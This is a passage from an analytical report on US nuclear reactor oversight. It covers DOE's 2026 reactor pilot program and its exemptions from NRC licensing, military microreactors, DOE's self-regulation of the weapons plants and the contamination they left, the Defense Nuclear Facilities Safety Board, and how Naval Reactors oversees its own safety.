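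DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies that August for its Reactor Pilot Program. Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented in DOE's history of authorizing reactors. Each company pays to design, build, operate and dismantle its reactor, as The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) reports. The company and DOE sign a partnership agreement, then an agreement on the safety design. DOE then reviews a preliminary and a final safety analysis and checks that the company is ready to operate before allowing the reactor to start.

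Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs that reached criticality by late November, five of them through the pilot program or its successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

| Reactor | Developer | First critical in 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April to May | Government test site in Nevada |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4 | Pilot program |
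| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | Pilot program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Pilot program |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | August 5 | Pilot program |
| eVinci, at one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | August 24 | Government test site in Nevada |

Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, also counts Aalo's as the fourth DOE-authorized reactor by July 4. DOE says this exceeded the President's goal. But Antares and Aalo tested theirs at Idaho National Laboratory, so at most two of the four were outside the national laboratories, and the order called for three.

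The tests were also modest. The Department of Energy described the first as a "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration", meaning that its chain reaction produced almost no heat. It could confirm the physics of a design, but not how the plant would behave over months at high temperature. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

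DOE has started to approve more demanding operations. In October it accepted a safety analysis for Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor, the industry's first such analysis to cover running at full power. In November it cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operations, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Kaleidos and a reactor from Last Energy each needed only DOE's readiness review and permission to start.

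#### Are these research reactors or commercial demonstrations?

Section 202 gives the NRC authority over a new DOE reactor used to demonstrate "the suitability for commercial application" of its design. Hogan Lovells' *How federal agencies are exercising reactor authority without the NRC* and Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026) conclude that DOE may approve reactors for its own research but may not use that power to avoid licensing for commercial projects. Both law firms advise reactor developers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the limits on DOE.

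The pilot program comes close to this limit. DOE says the program is meant to speed up commercial licensing. Last Energy's test reactor uses the same full-scale core as the 20-megawatt plant it hopes to sell, and the company says the test will validate its commercial performance.

DOE can argue that developing a design is research, even if a company later sells it, and that the test reactors do not supply a utility. This argument is convincing for a brief test at almost no power, but it will be weaker if a company runs its commercial design for months to show customers that it works. Hogan Lovells reports that agencies and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, often look at a project's real purpose, even if its power sales are incidental.

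The exemption for contractors is also hard to apply to the pilot program. Congress limited it to work "for the account of" DOE, but the companies are paying for their own reactors and expect to profit from the results. The NRC's regulation, in eCFR's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, also normally requires the work to be done at a site the government owns or controls. Oklo says Groves-1 was the program's first reactor to go critical on private land, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026).

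An agreement giving DOE control of the site might satisfy the regulation. Otherwise the NRC would have to find that the law permits the exemption and that the contract gives adequate assurance of safety. DOE therefore has a much clearer right to approve a test at its own laboratory than one on a company's land.

Electricity sales could cause another dispute. Section 44 of the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE sell power that its experimental reactors produce incidentally. Orrick says it remains unclear whether a private partner may sell that power on the government's behalf, and how much power a reactor can sell before sales become its main purpose.

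### Reactors for military bases

Executive Order 14299, also from May 2025, required the Defense Department to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. In October 2025 the Army announced Project Janus, in which companies will build microreactors that operate on bases under Army permits, with technical help from DOE. The Army has chosen Antares, Radiant and Westinghouse, among others. A year later Fort Benning hosted a site visit for three of Radiant's Kaleidos reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

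The Army and the AEC started an earlier reactor program in 1954, which brought eight reactors into operation between 1957 and 1976. For each reactor, the operator submitted a hazard report, and the AEC reviewed it internally and gave permission without public scrutiny. Ponangi and Lutz note that more military reactor projects are under way now than in the whole of that program.

The Defense Department has wider legal authority than DOE to operate reactors without an NRC license. Section 202 restricts only DOE's facilities, so its limit on supplying utilities does not apply to the military. In Hogan Lovells's view, DOE would need a license for a reactor whose purpose is to power one of its own sites, but the Defense Department would not need one for a reactor that powers a base.

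Specialists disagree about whether a reactor on a military base needs an NRC license if some of its electricity is sold to the public. Ponangi and Haemer argue that such sales don't affect the answer, because Congress separately allows the military to sell surplus power. In their view, it depends only on whether the reactor serves a military purpose, which the military department decides. Hogan Lovells and Orrick say the sales must remain incidental and that the NRC has jurisdiction if commercial use predominates.

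Section 110b supports Ponangi and Haemer's reading because it doesn't limit sales. But the reactor must still be "for military purposes" under section 91b, and that phrase would mean little if it covered a plant that sold nearly all its power to the public. The law firms' reading is safer for a developer who wants the exemption to survive a challenge. The question may rarely come up for the smallest reactors, because a base could use all the power they produce.

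Sources differ on which department has authority over Project Pele, a mobile reactor that the Defense Department is developing. Ponangi and Lutz say DOE is authorizing it, while Hogan Lovells lists it among reactors under military authority. Both may be partly right, because the two departments arranged for the project to run under DOE's auspices so that DOE's protection against accident claims would cover the contractors.

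Developers in the Army's Janus reactor program are not automatically protected against accident liability. The Price-Anderson Act provides accident insurance for NRC licensees, and DOE can indemnify its own contractors, but neither arrangement covers an Army reactor. The Army could make a similar agreement with DOE or use a separate law that lets the government indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work.

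### Speed and independence

The NRC still has to license any of these designs before a company can sell it for ordinary commercial use. But on October 22, 2026, it finalized a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors that DOE or the Defense Department has authorized (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Guidance on using the data took effect on November 23. The rule carries out part of Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to concentrate on risks the other departments had not already addressed.

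Supporters of this route can point to its speed. Antares had a critical reactor less than ten months after DOE selected its project, and Oklo took less than a year from groundbreaking. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has set targets of about 18 months for reviewing a new design and 12 months for one that repeats a reviewed design. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an earlier small reactor design from NuScale. The comparison is uneven, because a safety review for a commercial power plant covers far more than one for a zero-power test. Still, companies that can test a small reactor early will find some mistakes before they apply for a license, and the NRC will have measurements where it might otherwise have only calculations.

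The legal case for the route is also respectable. Congress has exempted government reactors from licensing since it first allowed licensing, and it kept most of that exemption when it created the NRC. Applicants must still show how the earlier work meets NRC requirements and account for any design changes. An October 2025 agreement between DOE and the NRC also lets NRC staff observe DOE's safety reviews, so they need not rely only on the finished documents.

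The main objection is that DOE promotes the reactors it is approving. The President gave it a deadline and a target number, and its officials present the results as the department's success. Chimi Zacot, a senior DOE nuclear official, said the program had "reset the nuclear industry's expectations for how quickly we can move" and had upheld the best safety standards. There is no sign that any of the seven tests was unsafe, but DOE's officials had a reason to approve the reactors, much as the AEC did when it approved Fermi 1. DOE's approval process also includes no public hearing, whereas the NRC holds hearings and publishes its safety evaluations.

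For small tests at almost no power, the speed seems worth the loss of independence. The risk is greater when DOE approves long runs at full power, and greater still if the NRC later relies on DOE's judgment about a commercial plant. NRC staff can check a temperature reading or a measurement of the chain reaction. But DOE's conclusion that a design is safe enough depends on assumptions about accidents that may never occur in a test, and the NRC would have to examine those assumptions again. Congress gave the NRC its own research office in 1974 so that it would not depend on promoters of nuclear power for evidence, and the new rule could bring back some of that dependence.

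## How the weapons plants regulated their own safety

After the breakup, ERDA and later DOE continued to both run the weapons plants and regulate their safety. There was more secrecy than in commercial nuclear power, and there were no licensing hearings.

### Who was responsible for safety

*Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes how the system worked in its first years.

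An assistant secretary at DOE headquarters wrote the safety policies and standards but could only advise the rest of the department. The program offices, including the one for weapons, were responsible for making sure the plants followed the standards. They had delegated nearly all of that work to DOE's field offices, where the safety staff reported to the office's manager, sometimes through other officials. The contractors at the plants had to both meet production targets and keep the work safe. GAO concluded that safety often competed with production, and that nobody at headquarters whose main job was safety could overrule the people responsible for production.

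DOE had not finished safety analyses for many of its older plants, and some of the completed analyses had missed hazards. DOE officials acknowledged that their safety staff lacked some of the necessary expertise. The department took most of its figures on radioactive releases from the contractors and did not always check those figures. It had not updated its emergency plans to meet the standard set after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

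GAO acknowledged that DOE had a good record on worker injuries and radiation exposures. But that record could not show whether waste was leaking into the soil or how well a plant would withstand a rare accident.

GAO thought an outside regulator would be the surest way to make safety oversight independent, but it decided against recommending one at the time because the work was secret and it was difficult to give outsiders access to weapons plants. Instead it urged DOE to have the headquarters safety office report to the Under Secretary, and the field safety staff report only to that office. It also suggested that Congress have the NRC review a sample of DOE's plants and report within a year.

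Two years later, the GAO report *DOE's safety and health oversight program at nuclear facilities could be strengthened* again called for a major reorganization. In the late 1980s, GAO was still objecting that DOE's field offices mostly approved the plants' safety analyses themselves. GAO also noted in 1988 that the assistant secretary for safety had for a time been in charge of the country's petroleum reserves and energy emergency planning as well.

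### What the plants left behind

The public learned mainly in the 1980s how badly the plants had polluted their sites. *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found evidence of contamination at most or all of the weapons sites. The contamination had reached soil, sediments, groundwater, rivers and wildlife.

| Site | Main weapons work | Setting |
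|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | 360,000 acres in the Columbia River Basin |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium and tritium | 192,000 acres, with over 50 huge underground tanks of high-level waste |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium "triggers" | A small site near the Denver suburbs |
| Fernald, Ohio | Uranium metal | 1,450 acres among farms, 20 miles from Cincinnati |
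| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Weapons components | 58,000 acres near Knoxville |

In May 1983 DOE admitted that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977, one of the largest known releases. In 1991 DOE still needed at least five years to find out how much contamination there was at most of the sites, and where. The Office of Technology Assessment could not rank the sites by danger because nobody had the data. It reported that DOE had historically avoided telling the public about releases and their possible health effects, which had made people near the plants deeply distrustful.

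In 1990 DOE planned to spend more than $30 billion on cleanup and waste in fiscal years 1992 to 1996. Most observers expected this to pay only for finding out how large the problem was, and the whole program might cost hundreds of billions. By 1995 estimates ran as high as $1 trillion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995). DOE had received over $23 billion for the work between 1989 and 1993 but had not completed the cleanup of any major facility.

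The breakup of the AEC did not cause most of this damage. The plants had expanded rapidly in the early 1950s, and an NRC license in 1975 could not have recovered mercury spilled twenty years earlier. Self-regulation may not explain all of it either. Private companies also polluted their land in those decades, and Congress only passed the main hazardous waste laws in the 1970s and 1980s. Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and DOE office for warship reactors, also regulates itself and has nothing like this record.

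But an outside regulator could have found the problem earlier and made it public. In 1981 GAO concluded that DOE had little assurance that its release figures were reliable. An independent inspector would have had a reason to check them and no production target to meet. DOE officials later acknowledged that safety and the environment had at times come second to making weapons, according to GAO's *Safety and Health Oversight at DOE Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1994).

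### The Oak Ridge lawsuit

The first major outside control came through environmental law. After DOE's admission about the mercury, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. They argued that Y-12 had to obey the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. DOE replied that the law exempted activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act, and that complying could force it to disclose secrets.

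The government's own lawyers doubted DOE's position. Theodore Olson headed the Justice Department office that gives legal opinions to the executive branch. In February 1984, while the case was pending, he advised in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (Olson, 1984) that the law generally applied to the weapons plants. In his view, DOE could escape particular requirements if it showed a real conflict, for example if a rule would make it reveal restricted data or stop it from doing work that Congress had authorized. This exemption was much narrower than DOE wanted. Later that year, the court ruled that the law applied to Y-12.

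The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states could then regulate hazardous waste at DOE's plants. Congress later passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law, so DOE could no longer ignore a state's order without risking a fine. The weapons program continued under this outside regulation, which weakens the claim that secrecy made such regulation impossible.

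The EPA and the states gained much less authority over radioactivity. DOE remained in charge of some radioactive waste and of radioactive releases to water, even though radioactive and chemical waste could be in the same ground. In 1991, the Office of Technology Assessment recommended that an independent body regulate DOE's radioactive waste as well (Los Angeles Times, 1991). DOE also remained responsible for nuclear safety inside the plants.

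### A board that can only advise

In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to review safety at the weapons plants. Until then, as the board later observed, the Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors had run the plants for nearly half a century without independent oversight. The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, and its technical staff works inside DOE's plants. If the board finds a serious problem, it can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation.

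The Secretary of Energy has to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's advice publicly but can reject it. The board cannot license a plant, issue an order or impose a fine. Sosson's DOE presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), still describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants.

Congress thus let the board's experts examine the plants but not interrupt weapons work. Their recommendations could still be hard to refuse, because experts with no stake in production had put a specific danger on the record, and a Secretary who ignored them would have to explain why if an accident followed. GAO judged in 1994 that the board and DOE's reforms had improved safety. But the board's influence depended on whether the Secretary, Congress or the public cared about what it said.

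DOE also gained the power to fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety requirements. Many of those requirements existed only as internal orders, which DOE had to reissue as formal rules before it could impose fines. About a decade later it had done so in only two of 11 safety areas, according to a summary of GAO's findings by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work. Some contractors did not have to pay fines at all, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. Formal rules made the contractors' obligations clearer, but DOE still enforced those rules while being the contractors' customer.

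### The attempt to bring in the NRC

In the 1990s, DOE came close to giving up self-regulation. In 1993 Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced she would seek outside regulation of worker safety. After a 1994 bill proposed that the NRC license all new DOE nuclear facilities, she appointed a committee to study the idea.

The committee reported in December 1995 that contamination and the immense cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed", as GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) recounts. DOE had also used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. The committee recommended outside regulation of nearly every aspect of safety at both weapons plants and laboratories. DOE would keep the specialized work of keeping nuclear explosives from going off by accident and, at least at first, would remain in charge of security.

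According to DNFSB (1996), the committee did not choose a regulator but named the safety board as a possibility. A DOE working group preferred the NRC for nuclear safety and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most American workplaces, for worker safety. It wanted Congress to pass the necessary law by the end of 1998 and the agencies to take over within ten years. Under its plan, the safety board would eventually merge into the NRC. DOE endorsed the plan in 1996 and promised to send Congress a bill, but never sent one.

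Energy Secretary Federico Peña chose to test outside regulation first. In November 1997, he and the NRC's chairman agreed to simulate NRC regulation at six to ten sites over two years. They completed three pilots, at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge, and a storage basin for used fuel at Savannah River. None of these sites had a nuclear reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination. GAO pointed out while the pilots were under way that facilities of those kinds had made people want outside regulation.

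The NRC found that it could license Berkeley and the Oak Ridge center immediately. The Savannah River basin would need some changes, but the NRC saw nothing dangerous enough to require prompt correction. OSHA ran its own simulations and found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious. It calculated that the fines would have totaled $75,000.

#### The dispute over cost

The NRC and DOE disagreed about what to conclude from the pilot projects. The GAO testimony *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999) compared the two agencies' estimates.

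| Cost for the three pilot sites | DOE's estimate | NRC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost of changing regulators | $7 million to $23 million | About $2 million |
| Yearly inspections | $2 million to $4 million | Less than $1 million |

DOE warned that an inflexible NRC could add $75 million in costs at the Berkeley laboratory alone. That figure came from a 1992 report and covered dismantling two old particle accelerators, which the laboratory had always planned to do. The laboratory had since told DOE that the work would cost about half as much. DOE also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge. The NRC had told DOE that it would probably waive both requirements.

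Secretary Bill Richardson, who succeeded Peña, ended the experiment in February 1999. He wrote to Congress that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the benefits DOE expected, and that their costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits. He worried about upgrading old facilities and about how often the NRC would allow exceptions. Five months earlier, DOE had told GAO that it would propose a law putting some of its research laboratories under outside regulation.

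The reversal surprised the NRC. At the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan complained that the report on Berkeley had been ready for most of a year while DOE refused to agree to it. He thought the cost of regulation depended largely on who held the license. If the University of California held it for Berkeley, the NRC could treat the laboratory much like a university campus. If DOE held it and continued all its own inspections, the government would be paying for two regulators.

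#### Was DOE right to stop?

For research laboratories like Berkeley, DOE's case against NRC regulation was weak. The largest cost it cited had little to do with the NRC, and it had ignored better figures from its own laboratory. The pilot sites had no serious safety problems, which suggested that the NRC would have little to fix there. But NRC regulation was also expected to help people outside DOE believe a finding that a laboratory was safe, and a short simulation could not measure that benefit.

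The weapons plants are a harder case. Greta Dicus, then a commissioner, told the March briefing that many DOE facilities were probably less safe than the NRC would want, and that bringing them under its rules would be very costly. In July, by then the NRC's chairman, she added in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (Dicus, 1999) that the commission might have to revise its rules for old buried waste. She also warned that its staff was the smallest in 20 years. Without more money, regulating DOE could distract the NRC from commercial plants.

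DOE could reasonably fear a large bill, and the NRC was "likely" to grant a waiver but not certain to. But if a plant needed expensive work because it was unsafe, the expense was a reason to have a regulator who would insist on the work. DOE's argument was stronger where the money would go to documenting old designs without making anyone safer. The pilots could not show how much of the cost would go to safety improvements and how much to documentation, because they left out every facility where the cost might be large.

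DNFSB (1998) had also advised Congress against outside regulation of the weapons plants, concluding that it would harm national security, raise costs and do little for DOE's credibility. Opponents feared that lawsuits could delay new buildings, including replacements for unsafe ones. The board knew the plants well, but its advice should be read with some caution because the working group's plan would have ended the board's separate existence.

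Congress did not impose outside regulation on its own initiative. By 2002, DOE officials described the department's position on it as "neutral" and wanted another study of the costs and benefits, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002).

### A separate agency for weapons

Concerns about spying, rather than safety, led Congress to reorganize the weapons program at the end of the 1990s. Investigators suspected that China had obtained secret information about the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former Senator Warren Rudman, reviewed that investigation and DOE's long record of security problems, and proposed restructuring the department. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which took over the weapons laboratories and plants in 2000.

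The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is semi-autonomous, meaning it belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE) but has its own chain of command. The Secretary of Energy sets its policy and directs its work through its administrator. Other DOE officials cannot give its employees orders. Congress hoped clearer lines of responsibility would make security harder to neglect.

This did not separate the operator of the plants from their safety regulator, since the Secretary was still responsible for both jobs. It may have made internal oversight harder. A DOE safety official outside NNSA who wanted a weapons plant to change something had to persuade the Secretary or NNSA's own managers, a weakness similar to the one GAO had criticized in 1981.

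A later advisory panel to Congress, led by the former aerospace executive Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies, judged that the reform had failed. It found that DOE and NNSA had overlapping staffs and confused lines of authority, and it recommended putting the Secretary more clearly in charge again. Although the weapons program had its own agency, its managers still disagreed with the rest of DOE about who had authority over them.

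### The safety board without a quorum

The safety board remains the only independent body that reviews nuclear safety across the weapons plants. It needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in October 2023 and again in January 2025, when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the board had been short of its full five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic.

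That October the term of its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, ended too. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term until October 2027. A change in the law for fiscal year 2020 had made vacancies more damaging because, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains, most members can no longer stay on after their terms until a successor arrives. By April 2026 the board had announced no new member.

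The staff continued to inspect plants. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), the board sent DOE a report in October 2025 on PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from DOE.

The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. DOE never had to follow those recommendations, but it did have to answer them in public. It can ignore informal advice from the staff without explanation. The conditions of an NRC license, by contrast, stay in force even when the commission has empty seats.

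## Why naval reactors are exempt from licensing, and how they are overseen

In October 2019 the Navy's nuclear program was operating 98 reactors, more than the 94 commercial power reactors the NRC regulated in 2025. None of the 98 needed an NRC license. Naval Reactors, which designs them for the Navy and DOE, also writes and enforces their safety rules. DOE did both jobs at the weapons plants too, with much worse results.

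### The legal basis

The exemption has two parts because the program belongs to two departments. The reactors in ships are exempt as military reactors under section 91b of the Atomic Energy Act. The program's prototypes, which are ship reactors built on land to test designs and train crews, are exempt because they are contractor-run DOE facilities that section 202 does not list.

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain and later an admiral, started the program in the late 1940s under an agreement between the Navy and the AEC, and led it for more than 33 years. When the AEC closed, his office went to ERDA with the rest of the military work. In 1977 Congress moved the office to DOE as a single unit. The statute, in CustomsMobile's *Naval reactor and military application programs*, makes the office responsible for "health, and safety matters" as well as research and design, jobs that Congress had separated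 for civilian power three years earlier.

Rickover retired in 1982. On February 1 of that year, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). The exemption from licensing came from the Atomic Energy Act, not from this order. The order settled who would be in charge of safety instead of the NRC, and it turned an arrangement Rickover had largely built himself into rules for his successors.

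A later President can normally revoke an executive order, but Congress protected this one in 1984 by providing that it would stay in force "until changed by law". Congress repeated the protection in 1999, when it put the program inside the new NNSA. The 1999 law, in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, made the program's director a deputy administrator of NNSA with direct access to the Secretary of Energy.

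On December 18, 2025, Congress moved the 1984 provision from title 50 of the U.S. Code, on war and national defense, to title 10, on the armed forces. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* gives the new text, which still keeps the order in force until Congress changes it. The move therefore did not change who regulates the reactors.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and OSHA also have no authority over the program. DOE's own worker safety rules do not apply to the program's facilities or activities either, under a provision that CustomsMobile reproduces.

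### One director in two departments

Under the 1982 order, the same person heads the program's Navy and DOE offices. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can end the term early or extend it only if both agree, so neither can dismiss the director alone over an expensive safety decision.

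The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and, through the head of NNSA, to the Secretary of Energy. The job covers the whole life of a reactor, from research and design through construction, operation and repair to disposal. The director also sets the safety standards for crews, workers and the public, and must approve the people chosen to operate the reactors.

According to the program's own handbook, *The United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Department of Energy, 2020), engineers at headquarters make all the major technical decisions. They keep representatives at the laboratories, prototypes, shipyards and main contractors to monitor the work.

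GAO (1991) described this oversight at the program's two laboratories, Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York, and at their prototype reactors. The program's field offices carried out 919 formal safety, health and environmental audits in three years. At Knolls, field office staff watched two prototypes for three hours every week, sometimes unannounced, and for 36 hours straight once a quarter. Teams from headquarters examined each prototype every two years.

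Contractors had to report even trivial mistakes. In one incident report, a worker entered a reactor compartment without his second radiation meter, although the first showed no exposure. In another, a student removed the wrong fuses, causing the reactor to shut down automatically. At the Idaho site, inspectors recorded 199 faults in radiation control in a single month, nearly all of them minor. The contractors told GAO that they concentrated on small faults to prevent serious ones.

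Sailors who will run a naval reactor spend 24 weeks studying theory and 24 weeks on a working training reactor, then must qualify again on their own ship. The contractors' shift supervisors at the prototype reactors had degrees in engineering or similar fields and at least five years of training, while the NRC required supervisors at commercial plants to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

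Naval Reactors does not fine its contractors. GAO's *Aircraft Carrier Dismantlement and Disposal* (2018) reports that, according to the Defense Department, the office can fine them but has chosen not to. It may need fines less than a regulator who visits from outside, because its own engineers approve the work and its representatives are on site.

### What the NRC does for the Navy

The NRC reviews naval reactor designs when Naval Reactors asks it to, and it can recommend changes but not require them. The AEC's regulatory staff or its outside advisory committee reviewed the early prototypes, and the NRC later took over much of this work.

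These reviews have had some effect. The NRC once found that a prototype might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered changes. In another case, a prototype in Idaho did not strictly meet the NRC's siting rules, because a hypothetical severe accident would have exposed people at the edge of the site to doses above the limit. The NRC accepted the site because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

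Naval Reactors also uses what the NRC learns from commercial plants. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis checked 360 NRC notices about problems with pumps, circuit breakers and other parts, and found that 30 were relevant to its reactors.

Private plants that make naval fuel need an NRC license to handle the uranium. Naval Reactors told GAO that it commonly uses companies licensed by the NRC or a state to manufacture, process and dispose of naval nuclear material. The NRC license covers the company's work at its factory, but gives the NRC no authority over how the Navy designs or runs the reactor that will use the fuel.

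#### Who regulates the scrapping of a carrier?

The two agencies disagreed about disposal when the Navy retired the eight-reactor USS Enterprise, its first nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Naval Reactors had overseen the disposal of about 130 reactors at a naval shipyard in Washington State, but that yard was overloaded, so the Navy considered using a commercial one.

Naval Reactors wanted the NRC or a state to regulate the commercial dismantling of the ship. It argued that the fuel had already been removed and that licensed companies routinely handled the kind of radioactive material that remained. It also pointed out that the NRC had an established system of fines and had experience with dismantling commercial plants. The NRC answered that it had no legal authority over waste from naval reactors. In early 2017, the same dispute led the Navy to stop seeking a contract to scrap an old refueling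 barge.

The agencies eventually agreed that the NRC would review the contractor's plan for the barge. The NRC recommended approval, and Naval Reactors handed the barge over in June 2021, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships. In August 2023 the Navy decided to send the Enterprise to a commercial yard too, with the NRC providing additional oversight of the radiological work (American Nuclear Society's *NorthStar, MARS to vie for USS Enterprise dismantlement contract*). NorthStar now has a $418 million contract to finish dismantling the ship by September 2030 (Nuclear Engineering International's *USS Enterprise dismantling contract awarded*).

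Agencies that regulate themselves rarely ask for an outside regulator. Naval Reactors had little experience overseeing this work in private yards. It also valued the NRC's rules, as a private company might, because clear rules would help bidders estimate their costs.

### The safety record

The naval reactors program produced its best-known figures itself, but GAO independently checked some of the record in 1991. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and a rem is a unit of radiation dose.

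| What the figure covers | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance traveled by nuclear ships, to October 2019 | More than 166 million miles | The program |
| Operation of all its reactors, to October 2019 | More than 7,100 reactor-years | The program |
| Effect on public health and the environment | No adverse effect | The program |
| Operation of nine prototypes, in the 1991 review | 247 reactor-years, with no accident that damaged fuel | GAO |
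| Workers' radiation doses since 1967 | Nobody above the federal limit of 5 rem a year | GAO |
| Workers' radiation doses since 1984 | Nobody above the program's own limit of 2 rem a year | GAO |

GAO did its own checking of what the program told it. A nuclear engineer on its staff studied the reactor designs. Its reviewers read over 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports, including all those since 1983 that the program had classed as more significant. They wrote to more than 4,000 employees at Knolls and its subcontractors to ask about problems, and investigated the specific allegations they received. They also took air samples and surveyed areas that employees said were radioactive.

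GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions in the naval reactors program. It had often testified about DOE's failures, but in April 1991 it told Congress that it was "a pleasure" to discuss "a positive program in DOE" (GAO 1991, quoted on a site for the program's alumni).

The review still found problems. During three months of asbestos removal at a Knolls prototype site in 1986, Navy personnel worked in air with more asbestos than federal law allowed. Old landfills and leaking drums had polluted the ground at the laboratories. Groundwater at Bettis contained more of an industrial solvent than drinking water standards permitted, though nobody in the area drank it. Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation in July 1990. The Idaho site listed 68 places that might be hazardous, of which 38 needed no action.

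Despite the program's exemption, outside agencies already had some authority over this pollution. The EPA and the states inspected the laboratories for chemical waste and releases to air and water. New York inspected Knolls and its nearby prototype site 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing it had to report.

GAO's evidence is limited mainly because it covered the laboratories and prototypes but not the ships, which account for most of the program's experience. The public has to rely largely on the Navy's own statements about the ships.

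### Why it did better than the weapons plants

Some of the difference comes from the work itself. A naval reactor keeps its radioactive waste sealed inside strong fuel elements, while extracting plutonium at the weapons plants left huge quantities of liquid waste. At Knolls, for example, the AEC researched plutonium separation from 1950 to 1954, before Naval Reactors was involved with the site. The research contaminated two buildings, several underground tanks and the soil where drums leaked. Nearly forty years later, Knolls was still treating groundwater from around one of the buildings.

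The program's record also leaves out one of the dirtiest steps, recovering the remaining uranium from used fuel. In 1991, Naval Reactors sent its used fuel to a separate DOE plant in Idaho for this work, and any resulting pollution counted against that plant.

Safety also mattered more directly to the Navy's mission than to that of a weapons plant, which could leak mercury for decades and still meet its production targets. Sailors live close to the reactor, and a serious accident could disable a warship or make other countries refuse visits from American nuclear ships, which the program says are welcome in more than 150 foreign ports. The Navy therefore had a strong reason to prevent accidents even without a regulator, though this reason would apply less to a slow leak at a laboratory.

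The usual explanation for the naval reactor program's success is that it concentrates responsibility in one person. In 2014 testimony that the Department of Energy quotes, Ron O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service partly credited the program's success to its clear mission, its director's high rank and long term, and a staff that understands the technology it buys. Rickover thought that if you couldn't identify the person responsible for a failure, nobody had ever really been responsible.

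This differs from the weapons plants, where responsibility for safety was scattered. But giving one person both jobs does not guarantee that the person will be careful. The AEC's commissioners also held both jobs when they approved Fermi 1. A director who cared mainly about delivering submarines on time could use the same powers to overrule the safety engineers.

O'Rourke also credited careful selection, constant training and strict procedures, and the asbestos failure supports his view. It happened under the same kind of director and in the same organization that controlled radiation so well. A board of five Naval Reactors representatives blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then wrote asbestos procedures and training modeled on those for radiation, assessed them six months later, and found that they were working. Concentrated responsibility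 was not enough without detailed rules and people trained to follow them, although it may have helped the program correct the problem quickly.

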